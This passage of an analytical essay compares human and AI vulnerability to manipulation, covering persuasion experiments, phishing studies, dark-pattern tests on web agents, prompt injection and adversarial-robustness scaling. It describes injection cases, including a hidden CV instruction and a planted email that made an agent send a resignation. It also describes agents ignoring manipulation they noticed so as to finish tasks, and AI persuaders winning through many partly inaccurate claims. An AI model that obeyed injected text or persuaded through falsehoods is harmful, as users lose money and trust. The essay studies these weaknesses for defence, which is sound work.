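Political persuasion is less like a controlled game, because a person who changes her mind may have heard a good reason to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people that measured how persuasive 19 language models were on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual seemed likely to matter less. The successful methods worked by getting models to use more information, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

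Researchers disagree about how much tailoring a message to its recipient makes it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the small effects in those experiments with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. It also describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, where AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. If tailoring adds little, persuasion differs from the attack on KataGo, which was closely fitted to its target. An approach that works on most people without much tailoring may exploit a weakness they share, or it may simply give them reasons to agree.

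Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers subtracted the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political. By this measure, the AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders:

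| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online recruits | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
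| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Two 4-hour sessions with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters talk to the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They gained one point, which could have been chance. Kellin Pelrine, by contrast, learned the ring attack from the Go adversary's records and then beat the program himself. The AI system's method was harder to copy because it depended on speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI system produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

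The limited version made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the unrestricted one made about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

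Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why making many claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: each claim may add a little, a longer list of arguments may be more likely to include one that convinces a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is clearly a weakness in judgement, but people who cannot tell true claims from false ones can be misled in any of these ways. Earlier experiments also suggest this, since AI systems have talked people both out of conspiracy theories and into them, and good evidence can't explain both results.

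The effect extended to money in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence. A conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by less than 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave. A short-lived effect might still be enough for a persuader who needs someone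 to vote or pay that day. Keeping a belief in place for a year would probably take repeated conversations, and nobody yet knows whether their effects would add up.

### Do people fall for the same trick twice?

The argument from Go assumes that a professional would stop falling for a trick after a loss or two. Employers collect evidence on a similar question by recording which staff click on links in harmless imitations of phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into following a link or giving away a password.

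*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of phishing tests on 19,789 employees of a Californian health system. Each employee received one test email a month. In the first month, 9.7 per cent clicked. By the end, 56 per cent had clicked at least once, 25.9 per cent at least twice and 9.8 per cent at least three times. Hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

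A short calculation helps to show whether being caught taught people much. Suppose every employee had the same chance p of clicking on each email, and earlier clicks made no difference. The share who never click in eight months is then (1 − p)⁸. Since 44 per cent never clicked, p is about 0.0975. The share who click exactly once is

8 × p × (1 − p)⁷ ≈ 0.38.

Subtracting these 38 per cent from the 56 per cent who clicked at all leaves 18 per cent who would click twice or more. If some emails are more convincing than others, the expected figure is even lower. The actual figure was 25.9 per cent, so people who had clicked once were more likely to click again than this model, which assumes no learning, predicts. Some may have learned something, but not enough to outweigh whatever made them likely to click in the first place.

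Training helped only slightly. The health system randomly assigned a fifth of the staff to a control group, who saw an ordinary error page when they clicked. The rest saw one of four kinds of training page, which told them they had fallen for a test. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. One reason is that over half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. People who had completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

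A Swiss study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), had a worse result. It followed 14,733 employees of a large company through eight phishing emails over 15 months. About 32 per cent clicked at least once, and 31 per cent of those clicked again. Half the employees were assigned to see a voluntary training page if they fell for an email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. In a later survey, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so false confidence may partly explain the difference.

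Victims of real fraud can also lose money more than once. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) draws on scammers' own records of 1.33 million Americans who paid in response to mail scams over 20 years. Victims in their seventies and eighties were 9 per cent more likely than victims in their fifties to be victimized again. Criminologists have two main explanations for repeated victimization. Some people may be at higher risk throughout, or being a victim once may itself raise the risk of it happening again. Snyder and Golladay, in *It Happened Again*, compared people who had suffered financial fraud once with repeat victims. They found some support for the idea that one fraud raises the risk of another, and less support for lasting differences in risk between people.

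These results refute the general claim that people don't fall for a trick twice. An employee who has learned to distrust one fake email may still trust the next, even though a security expert would see both as the same trick. KataGo has a similar difficulty with new kinds of ring. However, results from busy employees glancing at their inboxes are weak evidence about professionals who are concentrating on a game and have just lost to a strange plan, so the claim could still be true of attentive experts.

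### The case that people are hard to influence

Psychologists have also argued that people are much better defended than this evidence suggests. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out that people depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to errors and lies. They argue that people must have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation if communication is to remain worth the risk. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the theory's basic claims. Sperber (2013) replied, in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, that listeners' vigilance is a large part of why speakers are honest at all.

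The disagreement affects how to interpret the rarity of successful lies in everyday life. That rarity is evidence of strong defences if people are honest mainly because listeners would catch them lying. But if people are honest for other reasons, most listeners are seldom tested, and their record doesn't show much about how they would do against a determined liar.

Experiments with children support the idea that people have such defences, and show that vigilance appears early. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that children as young as three prefer information from a kind person to information from a nasty one. At about four, children begin to understand that what a known liar tells them is false, and to recognize a lie when they know that the speaker means to deceive them. They get better at recognizing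 lies over the next two years. But the experimenters had told the older children that the speaker was a liar or wanted to deceive them, which real deceivers try to hide.

Hugo Mercier, who helped develop the theory, has argued more broadly that people are hard to influence. Studies of mass persuasion give him some support. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a series of 59 randomized experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message or audience. They add that existing attitudes and limited attention have historically held back lasting, large-scale changes of opinion. Their own results partly fit this view. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 52 per cent still did not support it after discussing it with an AI system, and most of the average shift in opinion disappeared within months.

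In the same experiments, people hardly noticed when their partner's claims were false, although detecting falsehoods is surely one of the main purposes of vigilance. A defender of the theory could reply that the setting removed most of what people normally use to judge a speaker, such as his identity, motives and past reliability. That is a fair point about conversations with strangers, but a weaker one about AI systems, because labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive.

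A more basic limitation of the evolutionary argument is that it concerns averages. Listening can be worthwhile overall even if a skilled deceiver could exploit most listeners, as long as people rarely meet one. People also evolved any defences they have against other people, who write slowly, taking a minute and a half to produce 54 words. KataGo's self-play likewise left it unprepared for a different kind of opponent. The comparison is imperfect, because human liars have always had good reason to look for weaknesses in their listeners, whereas neither side in KataGo's practice games was searching for rings of stones.

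### How much of the protection comes from outside?

People may resist manipulation partly because their attackers get few tries, face a victim who remembers, and have no copy of the victim to practise on. The experiments relax some of these conditions, which gives a rough idea of how much each one matters.

When people chose between two squares, the lack of a copy of the person gave little protection, because an imitation built from the ordinary behaviour of 484 other people was good enough to practise on. Imitating someone through a political conversation is far harder, but researchers already worry about the data that could make it possible. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 example conversations, partly because a full set of transcripts, marked with how far each person's opinion moved, could help someone train a system to persuade.

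The small number of tries seems to matter a great deal. In the tests that Ho and colleagues analysed, the ten emails fooled just under 13 per cent of their recipients on average, with a range from 1.8 to 30.8 per cent. An attacker who tried all ten on a sample of staff and sent everyone else the best one could therefore more than double his success rate with only ten tries. Guo and colleagues gave their search 25,000 steps to find each weakness in an artificial network. A human attacker can't make that many attempts on one person, but he can spread them over many people. AI systems make this easier. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that they can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, adjust their approach based on earlier conversations, and carry on for as long as the other person will talk.

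Memory protects people less than one might expect, because it helps them only if they recognize that a new trick resembles an earlier one. It can also help an attacker. In the two-square task, the adversary steered people by controlling what they remembered about each side, which would not have worked on someone who immediately forgot each result. In the trust game, the adversary profited later because people remembered its early generosity.

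Some of the most effective protections work outside a person's mind. In the Swiss company, a short warning at the top of suspicious emails reduced clicks from 3,964 to 1,427 among equally large groups of staff. Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and found that the reports could reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes. A person who would have fallen for the email may therefore never see it. Engineers can put similar protections around a neural network, so a fair comparison should include them for both people and networks, or for neither.

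Holding the AI system to human speed and length reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or about 30 per cent, which is the clearest measurement of how much an attacker's limits matter. This suggests that people ordinarily resist persuasion partly because a human persuader can say only so much in the time available. Most of the effect remained even at human speed, though most people's opinions moved only modestly.

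None of these experiments steered people as completely as the Go adversary beat KataGo. That may be because people's minds are harder to steer, but no one has searched them for weaknesses nearly as hard. Dezfouli and colleagues describe a way to search harder, which they propose as a tool for designing experiments. After the first attempt, researchers would retrain the model that imitates people on how people responded, train a new adversary against it, and repeat, much as Guo and colleagues did with the monkey. If people's choices of the favoured square rose from 70 per cent towards 100 over a few rounds, much of their apparent robustness would be due to attackers' lack of practice. If the figure stayed near 70 however long the search continued, that would be good evidence that the mind limits how far others can steer it, at least in a task this simple.

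## Are language models gullible in the way people are?

Language models increasingly act as agents, which read email, browse websites and buy things on people's behalf. Agents face many of the tricks that people face online, as well as prompt injection through hidden instructions. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that current models are "far more gullible than people". OpenAI compares its agents to human staff whom customers try to deceive, and expects a good enough model to resist deception better than a person would.

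### Fast-food workers and support staff

Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the contents of the till. The worker refuses, and they attribute the refusal to three layers of defence. Instincts and cultural habits let people judge tone, motive and risk from very little information, and make them careful about losses they can't undo. Social norms lead people to remember who has helped and who has cheated. Institutions provide training, procedures and a manager to ask. People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex. When something feels wrong, they stop acting automatically and think again.

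Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models lack most of these defences. Models answer when they should admit ignorance, and they tend to please whoever is asking. They also fall for flattery, false urgency and appeals to what everyone else is doing, tricks that Schneier and Raghavan think wouldn't fool a child of eight or nine. The essay offers no measurements to support the comparison, and one of its examples counts against it. In the 1990s and 2000s, a scammer phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and talked managers into strip-searching their employees, despite the managers' instincts and workplace training.

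Schneier and Raghavan are more cautious about the cause, writing that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. They blame training choices for the models' overconfidence and eagerness to please, and engineering for the missing interruption reflex. They think only resistance to prompt injection needs fundamental advances in AI science. Developers could therefore fix most of the faults they list without a new kind of system, so those faults give little support to the claim that neural networks have hit a limit.

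In security, social engineering means getting information or access by deceiving people instead of breaking into software. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines prompt injection as a form of social engineering "specific to conversational AI". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering of people. Early models often obeyed a bare command planted on a web page. Newer models do so less, so attackers now embed the command in a plausible story. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss these attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

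OpenAI therefore recommends treating an agent like a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. Her employer assumes that some customers will mislead her, so it caps the refunds and flags suspicious messages. Similarly, software around ChatGPT checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to an outsider, then blocks the transfer or asks the user to approve it. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human worker, though it says that using one may not always be feasible or worth the cost. It offers no test of this forecast. But OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser with a built-in agent, says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

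The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading, because scams exploit human inattention, trust and hurry, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. The article argues that companies can train people to resist scams but only OpenAI can supply the technical fix, and that the comparison makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

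The point about training is weak, because phishing courses barely changed what employees clicked on in the large trial by Ho and colleagues, while OpenAI can retrain its model. Comparing an agent to an employee doesn't excuse the company either, since we usually blame whoever designed the job if one deceived clerk can empty the till. The claim about a technical flaw is much stronger, but it concerns why models fail and isn't evidence that they fail more often than people.

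### The same tricks on people and machines

Many experiments on whether AI agents can be deceived include no human participants. Reviewers of *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) raised this concern, because the agents' failures would be less worrying if people failed about as often. The researchers agreed, but replied that they couldn't use figures from earlier studies of people because those studies had used different websites and situations.

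Comparisons that use figures borrowed from other studies can mislead. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares borrowed human phishing rates of about 9 to 20 per cent with failure rates above 97 per cent for email agents whose operating instructions had been optimized to make them fail. The agents' failure rates show how much damage bad instructions can do, but they are weak evidence about whether agents are more gullible than people.

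A few recent studies have given language models and people the same test. In the one most favourable to models, *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) had seven language models and 1,201 members of the public act as financial advisers. A client asked about one of twelve investments, which ranged from index funds to schemes promising mathematically impossible returns. Some clients asked for an honest assessment and others sounded already convinced. In their first replies, people endorsed the fraudulent investments 13 to 14 per cent of the time, and the models never did.

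The client then pushed back, for example by citing research or the enthusiasm of other investors. Between 16 and 26 per cent of people reported that they had dropped their warning, depending on the type of fraud and how the client had first asked, compared with at most 8 per cent for the models. This second gap is less certain, because a language model that judged people's written responses found fewer dropped warnings than they had reported, and more than a quarter of people had written something too short or off-topic to judge. Among the models, warnings from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, weakened by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while those from Claude and Gemini grew slightly stronger.

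The models' advantage is partly due to caution. They endorsed the low-risk investments only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for people, and a general reluctance to endorse investments would also lead them to endorse fewer frauds. But caution can't explain the whole advantage, because the models gave strong warnings about the frauds and almost none about the low-risk funds.

Models have done less well in tests on websites. These tests use dark patterns, design features meant to push visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive delivery. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested six agents and a group of people on 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the artificial sites, the designs steered agents in 60 to 79 per cent of attempts and people in 31 per cent. The agents completed nearly every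 task when the manipulative features were removed, so the tasks themselves were not too hard.

The researchers adjusted the artificial sites once after seeing how an agent handled them, which may have made the tricks work better on agents than on people. They could not adjust the real sites this way, and agents still did much worse than people there.

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found that people and AI agents avoided manipulation at similar rates. They inserted dark patterns, which are manipulative design features, into 55 live consumer websites while people or agents were using them. The 29 human participants thought they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 of them believed the dark patterns were part of the sites. People avoided the manipulation 67.5 per cent of the time, and the five agents between 62.4 and 68.3 per cent. Both did worst on hidden information,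 preselected options and confusing wording. However, a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. People avoided preselected options 44 per cent of the time and agents between 13 and 37 per cent, but even that difference could have been due to chance. The participants were also young, well educated and used to shopping online.

| Study | What counts as a failure | People | AI systems |
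|---|---|---|---|
| Powdthavee | Endorsing a fraudulent investment in the first reply | 13–14% | 0% |
| Guo, Wolfe and colleagues | Falling for a dark pattern on a live site | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Falling for a dark pattern on a saved real site | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Falling for a dark pattern on an artificial site | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |

People did about equally well in the two web studies, but the agents' results differed. Three of the underlying models appear in both studies. One of them, GPT-5, fell for 71 per cent of the tricks on the artificial sites in *DECEPTICON* and 32 per cent of those in *SusBench*. The results differ most for false signs of popularity, such as invented reviews or claims that many other people are looking at an item, which steered agents 60 to 94 per cent of the time in *DECEPTICON* but only about 7 per cent in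 *SusBench*. *DECEPTICON* therefore seems to support Schneier and Raghavan's claim that appeals to the crowd easily fool models, while *SusBench* seems to contradict it.

The studies used different designs and different software to connect GPT-5 to the web, and that software can greatly affect the results. In *SusBench*, some agents saw only a picture of the page, as a person does, while others also received a list of its buttons. Agents with the list avoided at least 93 per cent of pop-up advertisements whose close button was hard to see, compared with 66 per cent for agents with only the picture. But the list sometimes left out the small word "Advertisement" printed near a fake button, and most of the agents that relied on it fell for disguised advertisements more often. As in the experiments on vision, differences in the information a system receives can look like differences in judgement.

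*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) compares models with people on a task that requires a series of choices. Nudges, which are small changes in how the options are presented, were already known to affect people on this task, but they affected models considerably more.

Even when people and agents fail on the same designs, they may do so for different reasons. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 16 dark patterns and examined the reasoning the agents wrote before each action. People tended to skim, and to accept demands such as compulsory registration because so many websites make them. Agents concentrated on finishing the task. Sometimes an agent's written reasoning mentioned the manipulation, but the agent went along with it because avoiding it would have taken extra steps. When a site slipped an extra item into the shopping cart,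 70 per cent of people noticed and removed it, while agents in similar situations left such items in.

That correction is close to the interruption reflex that Schneier and Raghavan describe, and people clearly had more of it here. Tang and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks and rarely penalizes them for unsafe shortcuts. If they are right, changing the rewards should strengthen the reflex in agents.

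This may also explain why the models made such good financial advisers. Powdthavee's clients asked them directly about an investment. On the websites, the agent encountered the manipulation while doing some other task, and nobody had asked it to look for it. Schneier and Raghavan make a similar point with their restaurant example. A chatbot will say no if someone asks whether a worker should give a customer all the money, but it might not refuse while taking orders. In Firestone's terms, such a model has the competence to recognize the trick but fails in performance.

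All the web agents in these comparisons ran on models from 2025 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced, and none of the tests gave an attacker much chance to adapt. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, gave six newer agents old phishing emails from public collections, and the agents handled every one safely. The researchers then used a program to tailor emails to each agent. Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 0.12 on untailored artificial emails to 0.95 on tailored ones, where 1 is the worst possible result. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little. Attackers who adapt to a defence have also beaten many published defences. We can't say whether people would do better against emails tailored this thoroughly, because no people took this test.

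### Instructions and data in one channel

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may be worse than SQL injection, a superficially similar older attack. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly built website, an attacker can type a command into a box meant for a name, and the database will carry it out. Programmers learned to send the command and the name separately, so the database can never treat the name as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, one of the centre's technical directors, explains why this solution isn't available for current language models.

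A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page or email all go into that sequence. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve him. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give the recruiter's instructions priority. But the marks are only more input, and the model separates data from instructions only as well as it has learned to.

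David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. He recommends limiting what the model can do, and approvingly quotes a rule that a model reading text from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool for it. This advice is much like OpenAI's cap on refunds, although OpenAI bases its advice on a comparison between models and people, while David C explains how models differ from other software.

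People also receive orders and information through the same eyes and ears, which is partly why the caller who posed as a police officer succeeded. But a person usually keeps track of who is speaking. A recruiter who finds a line in a CV ordering her to approve the applicant knows that the applicant wrote it, and sees no reason to obey. To control her, the applicant would have to deceive her, for instance by making her believe the order came from her boss. The wording alone is sometimes enough to control a model. The Decoder is right that this is a different kind of weakness from ordinary human gullibility.

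*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that models that resist social engineering often don't resist prompt injection, which suggests that prompt injection is not simply social engineering aimed at machines. On one of its measures, where a higher score means a more vulnerable agent, GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1 to 68.8 per cent when the researchers added injected instructions to a scam. Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0 to 15.6 per cent, apparently because it detected the injection and became more defensive. GPT-6 had the lowest score against the plain scams, at 16.9 per cent, but rose to 42.5 per cent with the injected instructions.

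These results complicate OpenAI's forecast, because a future model might recognize every con artist and still obey an instruction hidden in a CV. But Opus 4.6 shows that a model can learn to treat injected instructions as a warning sign, even though they arrive in the same channel as the rest of its input.

Today's language models take commands and untrusted text through a single channel, but not all neural networks do. KataGo's network receives a board position, with no instructions to override, yet it still loses to attacks that use rings of stones. Separating the channels in a language model would not be simple, because users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document, such as an installation manual. The agent has to work out which instructions the user would endorse, and it can't do that just from a label that marks the document as data. Schneier and Raghavan say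 they don't know whether anyone can build a single-channel language model that is immune to prompt injection.

The harm the confusion can do depends on how the model is deployed. A model that only summarizes web pages can give a misleading summary, while one with access to a bank account can lose the user's money. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who points out that traditional browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, while browsers with agents let a page's content influence the browser's actions.

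Tang and colleagues tested a common safeguard, human supervision. When people watched an agent work and could step in, avoidance was higher for 10 of the 16 dark patterns than when people worked alone, unchanged at 100 per cent for four, and lower for two. For harmful default settings, it rose from 33 to 80 per cent. But supervisors often succeeded by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the manipulation. They reported noticing fewer dark patterns than people who worked alone, partly because they looked only at what the agent had selected.

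### Identical copies without a memory

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they don't differ from one another the way employees of a company do. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) treats repeated runs of agents rather like participants in a psychology experiment. Preselecting a product raised the share of agents that chose it from about 50 per cent to 92 per cent, or to 86 per cent when the agents reasoned at length first. Runs varied because models generate text with some randomness, not because the agents had lasting differences like those between people. Copies can therefore give different answers, but under the same conditions each has the same chance of giving any particular answer.

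An invented example shows how this helps an attacker. Suppose he has 20 tricks, and each one fools 5 per cent of people. If he uses one of them on 1,000 clerks, he can expect to fool about 50. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one model do the clerks' work. Each trick has a 5 per cent chance of working on that model, and a trick that works on one copy works on them all. If he picks a trick blindly, he can still expect 50 successes on average. But if he can rehearse on a copy of his own, he can try all 20 first. The chance that at least one works is

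1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

so he can now expect about 640 successes. The calculation assumes that the tricks succeed or fail independently, and that nobody notices the attack and stops it. The danger comes from combining identical copies with private practice, which is also what the Go adversary had.

To find weaknesses first, OpenAI trained a language model to attack its Atlas agent and let the attacker see how the agent would reason and act in a simulation before settling on an attack. In one case, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a more resistant version and gave it to every Atlas user. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the updated agent catches that attack and asks the user what to do, which is a simple form of interruption reflex.

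Copies of a model share its weaknesses, but a fix can also be copied to all of them, whereas no employer can correct a weakness in thousands of staff overnight. However, the retrained Go programs still lost to new adversaries, so a model's success against a known manipulative email is weak evidence that it will resist the next one.

None of this is unique to neural networks. A bug in an ordinary program is present on every computer that runs it, and the program's maker can fix every copy with one update. Operators can also make copies less alike, for example by giving them different instructions or having a different model check their actions.

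Whether a model remembers past attacks also depends mostly on how it is deployed. A clerk who turned away a suspicious caller yesterday will probably be wary if he rings again today. Most deployed models start each conversation with no record of an attacker's earlier failures, so he can keep changing his story until one version works. Operators can keep that record outside the model. David C advises them to log failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may expose him. OpenAI runs separate monitoring programs that it can update quickly when it discovers a new attack. These do a similar job to the Swiss company's button for reporting phishing emails.

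A model can use a log to see that someone has tried a trick before, but it still has to recognize the same trick in a different form, which KataGo and the employees in the phishing tests often failed to do. How quickly a language model could learn this from a few failed attempts depends on the network itself rather than on the quality of the log.

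## Does robustness grow with size, training and thinking time?

Developers usually improve a neural network by making it larger, training it on more data, or letting it compute longer before it answers. The two readings differ on whether these improvements should also make attacks harder. Researchers have measured the trend in some detail for small photographs, and more roughly for language models.

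### A slow climb on small photographs

The best-studied case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, such as horses, ships and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3 per cent of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test pictures that a network still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At the start of 2024, the best networks labelled nearly all the unaltered pictures correctly, but the highest robust accuracy was 71 per cent.

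A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked whether the networks were simply too small or had too little data. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million computer-generated pictures. They used adversarial training, which looks for the weights that minimize

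average over pictures of [max L(f(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the correct label y. For each picture, the training program searches for the change δ that increases the loss the most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed picture. The search takes ten steps, so training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

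The team then fitted a formula to the results. For computer-generated pictures as good as real ones, they estimated that

loss = 6.69 ÷ N^0.24 + 9.89 ÷ D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. A larger network or more pictures will reduce the loss, but never below 0.48. Progress is slow because the exponents are small. To halve the part that depends on N, a network needs 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as many weights. To halve the part that depends on D, it needs about 20 times as many pictures. The cost of training grows with N × D, so halving everything that scale can remove takes about 18 × 20 = 360 times as much computation.

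To turn losses into accuracies, the team drew a straight line through the results of networks they had trained:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

At a loss of 0.48, this line predicts a plateau of 89.8 per cent. It fits the trained networks closely, but none of them came near that loss. An accuracy of 74 per cent corresponds to a loss of about 0.69 on the line. Another formula that the team fitted put the lowest possible loss at 0.52, which would mean a plateau at 87 per cent.

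The finding that progress takes a lot of computation is better supported, because it describes the range the team measured. A practical test also supported the formulas. They implied that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen, and a network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. The team's best network reached 73.71 per cent after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The team estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

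### Do people also stop at 90 per cent?

The team then looked at what the network was getting wrong. Three of its members tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and got about 64 per cent of them right on average. If they would also have got all the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the full set would be

(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 90.5 per cent,

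which is almost exactly where the scaling formula levels off. The team concluded that nobody can score 100 per cent on this benchmark, because some of the attacked pictures no longer show what their labels say. They used GPT-4 as a fourth judge and classed 727 pictures as invalid. In 39 per cent of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently drawn a recognizable picture of something else.

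The study is good evidence that the benchmark contains several hundred such pictures. It used only three judges, but they looked at every picture that had fooled the network, and they probably wouldn't have independently mistaken a picture for the same thing unless it looked like that thing.

The study is much weaker evidence that human accuracy levels off at 90 per cent. The judges were researchers on the project. They did not label the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and people surely make some mistakes on those too. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the other 2,629 pictures in their original form, so the attack did not cause all the judges' errors.

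A bigger problem is that the attack was designed to fool the network. The team acknowledges in a footnote that the result does not show how people would do if someone attacked them. The human score also depends on which network the attacker chose. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes designed to fool an ordinary network barely affect people, so people would probably have scored well above 90 per cent on such pictures. The match between the two figures may therefore be a coincidence.

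The 727 invalid pictures explain only about 7 of the roughly 26 points the network lost to the attack and to ordinary mistakes. On the remaining pictures, the network scored 79.5 per cent and the people scored an estimated 96.5 per cent.

### The record since then

The best score has risen very little since early 2024. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised it from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent without training a new network. They measured the average of each internal signal in the finished Livermore network over the training pictures, then replaced any signal close to its average with that average. This removes small fluctuations, which carry little information about the picture but which an attacker can add together in large numbers, as in the panda example.

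This kind of defence needs careful testing because it makes the network's response flat wherever it blocks a signal, and flat stretches can stall an attacker's search without removing the weakness. AutoAttack reduces this concern by including a black-box attack that does not rely on slopes. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of methods, and a new attack designed for this particular defence might do better.

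Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97 per cent with a vision transformer, a different design from the Livermore team's convolutional networks. Their smaller transformer had scored 71.31 per cent. They gained the extra 3.7 points by using a larger version and training it for five times as many passes through the data. Going by the training speeds they report, this took about 16 times as much computation. The two designs scored within a point of each other, and both needed a great deal of computation.

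*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.28 per cent as the highest score on RobustBench, the main public ranking of such networks. Its comparison includes no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024, so the standstill may be partly due to researchers moving on to other problems.

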